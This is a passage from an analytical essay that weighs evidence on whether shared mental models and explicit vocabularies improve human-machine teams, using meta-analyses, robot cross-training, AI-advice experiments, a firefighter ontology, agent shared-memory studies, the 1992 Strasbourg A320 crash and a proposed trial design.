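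| Studies | Corrected correlation with performance |
|---|---|
| All | 0.38 |
| With objective measures, such as targets destroyed | 0.31 |
| With subjective ratings, such as a supervisor's | 0.44 |
| Of knowledge held in common | 0.32 |
| Of complementary knowledge | 0.44 |
| Experiments | 0.35 |
| Other designs | 0.36 |

The lower figure for objective measures is probably the safer guide, because a supervisor who sees a team working smoothly may rate its results too generously. The advantage of complementary knowledge is less certain. Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017) added newer studies in *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* and found that knowledge held in common had a stronger link with performance than complementary knowledge did. So it isn't clear whether a commander gains more from understanding the drone's task in the drone's terms or from knowing which questions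 its software can answer.

Some results don't fit the theory well. In the 2010 analysis, the correlation between shared models and performance was 0.28 for highly interdependent teams and 0.38 for moderately interdependent ones, although one would expect shared models to matter most when members depend heavily on each other. The margins of error overlap, so this difference may be chance. *Investigating linear and interactive effects of shared mental models* (Smith-Jentsch, Mathieu and Kraiger, 2005), a field study, compared the mental models of 306 air traffic controllers with safety and efficiency records from 47 airports. Neither of the two kinds of shared model it measured had a significant direct link with safety or efficiency, although the two in combination predicted both. A study of 47 airports would miss a true correlation of 0.29 about half the time, so the lack of a significant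 direct link isn't strong evidence of no effect. But it is a reason not to assume that results from student teams apply to experienced professionals with established procedures.

*Conditioning team cognition* (2023), an analysis of 107 studies, suggests a reason for such differences. It found that team cognition matters most when a team has little other support, such as good leadership, structure or technology. Controllers have plenty of structure, but the crew of a minehunter has less support once its underwater drones are out of contact. Van Diggelen and colleagues argue that common ground is essential in that situation because the drones may have to solve problems while unable to communicate.

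### Whether sharing a model causes the improvement

Shared understanding and team performance could also be correlated for other reasons. Teams that work well together may come to understand the task similarly, and long experience could improve both their understanding and their results. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus describe teamwork and team cognition as influencing each other.

Cohesion and teamwork together explained 11.6% of the variation in team performance, and adding team cognition raised this to 18.4%. This makes it less likely that shared mental models are just a by-product of getting along well, but it doesn't rule out unmeasured causes, such as ability.

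Experiments are better suited to this question, and in the table their correlations are about as large as those from other studies. But researchers can't give a team a shared mental model directly. They can give it extra training or a better briefing, which may also improve each member's skills. If trained teams then have more similar mental models and perform better, the similarity could still be a side effect of the training and not the cause of the better performance.

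A team can also share a mental model that is wrong. Lim and Klein (2006) discuss the view that mental models improve performance only when they are both shared and accurate. If the commander and the drone's planner both work from a battery life of 40 minutes when the real figure is 20, they will coordinate smoothly until the drone loses power and crashes.

### Experiments with robots and AI advice

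There is much less evidence on teams that include machines, and little of it comes from real work. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier review, which found that most of 76 studies of people working with autonomous systems took place in laboratories.

In one of the clearest experiments, from 2013, Stefanos Nikolaidis and Julie Shah of MIT borrowed cross-training from human teams, whose members sometimes swap jobs to learn what to expect of each other. They had 36 people train with a virtual robot on an assembly task in which the person placed screws and the robot drilled them. In one group, people taught the robot by rewarding good actions. In the other, people swapped roles with the robot for part of the training, so that its software could learn from how they did the robot's job.

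Everyone then did the task with a real robot in the normal roles. MIT News reports that people and robots in the cross-trained teams spent 71% more time working simultaneously, and that the people spent 41% less time idle. In these teams, the robot's software also predicted the person's next action with less uncertainty, and the person's and robot's models of the task were more similar by a separate measure.

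Because the groups differed only in how they trained, this is good evidence that cross-training made the teams more fluent, but weaker evidence that the shared model was responsible. The robot may simply have learned its job better, since demonstrations contain more information than rewards. The researchers also measured how smoothly the teams worked, which doesn't show whether they drilled holes in the right places. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) adds that complex tasks need many training rounds because the software has to learn a separate model of each person.

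The training involved no special vocabulary, so the experiment isn't evidence for ontologies in particular. If anything, it suggests that practice can provide some of the benefits designers hope to get from a common language.

One useful part of a mental model is knowing when a machine is likely to be wrong. In experiments published in 2019, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people inspect products on a simulated production line. For each product, people could accept an AI system's recommendation or check the product themselves, and accepting a wrong recommendation cost far more than accepting a right one earned. People did better when a simple rule described the system's errors. In a related experiment, an update that made the system more accurate could make the team perform worse, because people had learned where the old version failed.

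Suppose a drone's software classifies 100 vehicles. It misclassifies all 20 photographed at night and classifies the other 80 correctly. A commander who knows this checks and corrects the 20 night images, so the team makes no mistakes. An update then fixes the night errors but introduces 10 errors in the daytime images. The software's accuracy has risen from 80% to 90%, but a commander who still checks only the night images will accept all 10 errors.

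These experiments used simulated AI advice and simple products, so the numbers wouldn't carry over to current models. The problem probably still exists, since developers now update models often and a large model's errors rarely follow a simple rule. A vocabulary could help if it let developers announce where an updated model makes errors, but the experiments didn't test that.

### Tests of an explicit vocabulary

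The search-and-rescue ontology from Delft University of Technology and TNO is one of the few that professionals have used in a realistic exercise. Saad, Hindriks and Neerincx built it from terms that firefighters commonly use (*Ontology Design for Task Allocation and Management in Urban Search and Rescue*). It describes the people and robots on a team, their equipment, the disaster site and the tasks. If a team leader wants a photograph of a leaking barrel, software using the ontology can suggest an operator whose ground robot has a high-resolution camera and enough battery.

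Three teams of firefighters tried the system over two days at a training site in the Netherlands, after an introduction of about 20 minutes. In an industrial explosion scenario, each team had to scout the site, find an unidentified barrel, inspect it and close it. All three team leaders said in informal interviews that the concepts were clear and the suggestions worked as expected.

The leaders also asked for a simpler form for entering tasks. They wanted the software to fill in or hide many of its fields, which covered priority, status, required capabilities, battery level and workload. The firefighters who carried out the tasks didn't update their status during the work, because in a real mission they report only when they finish or have a problem. The shared record could therefore be out of date even though everyone understood its terms.

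Saad and colleagues conclude that the ontology helps people share information and helps the team leader. The interviews support only the claim that firefighters could understand and use it. The researchers didn't compare these teams with teams using paper notes or radio, and they didn't report how quickly or safely anyone finished. The teams also received the ontology, a new interface and automatic suggestions together, so even if the study had measured an improvement, any of the three could have caused it.

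Van Zoelen's rescue experiment came closer to a proper test, because some teams worked without the ontology of collaboration patterns. The ontology helped teams, but not in complex situations, where help would be most valuable. The studies in which people could see and correct a model's named concepts also found modest benefits at best.

XSynth, a recent system for helping people understand each other, turns each team member's picture of a problem into a graph of linked concepts and combines the graphs. Lindley and colleagues report that in a 2026 evaluation with ten design teams, members felt more strongly that they shared a mental model. But people can feel that they share a model without predicting their partners correctly, and questionnaires may be poor at detecting the difference. In the 23 studies that DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus combined, sharing measured by questionnaire had almost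 no correlation with how well teams worked together (−0.05), while sharing measured by ratings of how concepts relate had a correlation of 0.27.

### Written context and shared memory for AI agents

Many teams now give AI agents their goals, definitions and instructions in written files, an informal and easily made version of a designed vocabulary. Gloaguen and colleagues found that such files raised costs without generally improving success. An agent has to process the file whether or not it needs the contents, and much of its content may be easy to find elsewhere. The result concerns how well agents complete tasks, so a file could still help people who review the agents' work or take it over.

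Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026) got more encouraging results by simulating whole teams in *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*. They gave the teams 38 data-analysis tasks from archaeology. One task was to find the century in which house sizes and the number of daggers both fell significantly for the second time. Each team had one AI agent and up to two simulated people, one focused on the data and the other on the meaning of the question. The agent and the simulated people all used the same language model, DeepSeek V3.2.

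Some teams began by writing a shared memory, which recorded who knew what, who was responsible for what, how they would work and what evidence the answer needed. Some had approval steps, where a particular member had to agree before certain actions took effect. Each of the 13 kinds of team did each of the 38 tasks three times, for a total of 1,482 sessions. The table shows the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

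| Simulated people working with the agent | Neither aid | Shared memory | Approval steps | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data specialist | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Researcher | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

The agent scored 0.71 alone, so adding two helpers without any structure made the result worse. In one case, a collaborator's request for a check never became binding, and the agent submitted an answer that was off by more than two thousand years. With both aids, the three-member team scored 0.76, which is 0.13 higher than without them but only 0.05 higher than the agent alone. That 0.05 difference is about equal to the standard error on each score.

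In the last two columns, the three-member team's score rises from 0.64 with only approval steps to 0.76 with both aids, but this difference combines the effect of having a memory with the effect of teams choosing their own approvers. The researchers chose approvers in advance for each type of action for the teams with only approval steps, while teams with both aids chose their own as they wrote the memory.

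Comparing teams with only a memory to teams with neither aid avoids this problem, but writing the memory involved a discussion before the task, and the three-member teams sent an average of 15 messages instead of 6. That discussion might have helped even if the team had never used the written record. Scores were also higher with the memory in only two kinds of team, and lower in the third. Kotalwar and colleagues call these comparisons diagnostic and don't present them as a clean test of each part.

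The study's more basic limitation as evidence on shared vocabulary is that the memory mostly recorded responsibilities and standards of evidence. Every member was also the same language model, so they probably already used words in much the same way. Two copies of a model also do better in reference games than a person and a model. A team with real people would start with larger differences in vocabulary, and might gain more from a written record or ignore it as the firefighters ignored the status field.

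### The Air Inter crash near Strasbourg

On 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 flown by the French airline Air Inter crashed into a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The crash is a well-known case in which a machine may have interpreted a number differently from how a person meant it.

The pilots could tell the autopilot how to descend by setting either an angle (the flight path angle) or a speed (the vertical speed). They used the same knob for both, and a button switched between the two modes. The control panel showed vertical speed in hundreds of feet per minute, so a descent of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "−33", while a descent of 3.3 degrees appeared as "−3.3".

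The approach called for a descent of about 3.3 degrees. At a ground speed of 140 knots, or about 14,200 feet per minute, the aircraft should lose

14,200 × tan(3.3°) ≈ 820 feet per minute.

It descended at about 3,300 feet per minute, four times as fast as it should have. A pilot who wanted a 3.3-degree descent but had left the autopilot in vertical speed mode could have produced exactly this rate.

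The French commission that investigated the crash didn't establish with certainty why the aircraft descended so fast. In its final report, it said the crew had fairly probably confused the modes or selected the wrong value. It thought a fault in the control panel was very unlikely but couldn't exclude it. The crew also failed to notice the rapid descent. The commission pointed to a heavy workload late in the approach and too little cross-checking between the pilots, and the aircraft had no system to warn them they were too close to the ground.

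If mode confusion was the cause, a better glossary wouldn't have prevented the crash, because both terms had exact definitions that pilots learned in training. The pilots would have been wrong about which one the autopilot was using at that moment. Airbus later changed the panel to show vertical speed with four digits, so that "−3300" is harder to mistake for "−3.3". A drone display could have the same fault if "200" meant metres from the village in one mode and metres above it in another.

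The crash shows how serious such a mismatch could be, but a single case can't show how often mismatches cause accidents or how many accidents a clearer vocabulary would prevent.

### What a decisive trial would look like

A trial of shared vocabulary has to separate the effect of the vocabulary from the effects of everything that usually comes with it. Suppose researchers recruit people to command a simulated drone and randomly assign them to four conditions.

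| | Practice predicting the drone | Same time spent on ordinary missions |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit vocabulary | Condition 1 | Condition 2 |
| Same information in plain language | Condition 3 | Condition 4 |

Everyone would use the same drone and receive the same facts about it. Otherwise the group with the vocabulary might do better just because its members knew more. The developers would also have to test the semantic anchors beforehand, so that a software failure didn't count against the vocabulary.

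Before each mission, the researchers would measure how accurate people's mental models were by describing new situations and asking what the drone would do. This would be a better test than asking people whether they felt they understood the drone. The drone's software would make similar predictions about the person. Researchers could also look for mismatches in the partners' actions, as Seo and colleagues did in 2021 for simulated healthcare teams, according to Lindley and colleagues.

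The researchers would judge the teams by mission results, such as threats found, time taken and flights over forbidden areas. In some missions they should cut the radio link, since teams may need a shared model most when they can't talk. In others they should give the drone a new commander or update its software halfway through, to test whether the vocabulary transfers better than habits do. They should also run the drone without a commander for comparison. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, notes that teams of people and AI tend to do worse than the AI alone on decisions, so a vocabulary might improve a team and still leave it worse than the drone alone.

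Measuring both predictions and mission performance would show how the vocabulary works, if it does. If both improved, that would support the theory that the vocabulary works by building a shared mental model, although the better predictions could still be a by-product. If only mission performance improved, the vocabulary would probably be helping in some other way, for example because a reasoner detects contradictory orders. If only predictions improved, the result would resemble that of Van Zoelen's earlier study with Schoonderwoerd, in which people understood the robot better but the team performed no better.

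Such a trial would need to be larger than most of those so far. It would need about 126 teams in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between teams with and without the vocabulary. Testing whether the vocabulary helps teams more when they haven't practised than when they have would take about 500 teams, for a difference of the same size. That many teams may be affordable in a simulator, but hardly with firefighters.

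The researchers would also need to record how much time experts spent building the vocabulary. If they spent 400 hours and the vocabulary saved two minutes per mission, it would take 12,000 missions to recover that time. Preventing even one serious accident could be worth far more than those 400 hours, but accidents are too rare for a trial of this size to show whether the vocabulary prevents them.
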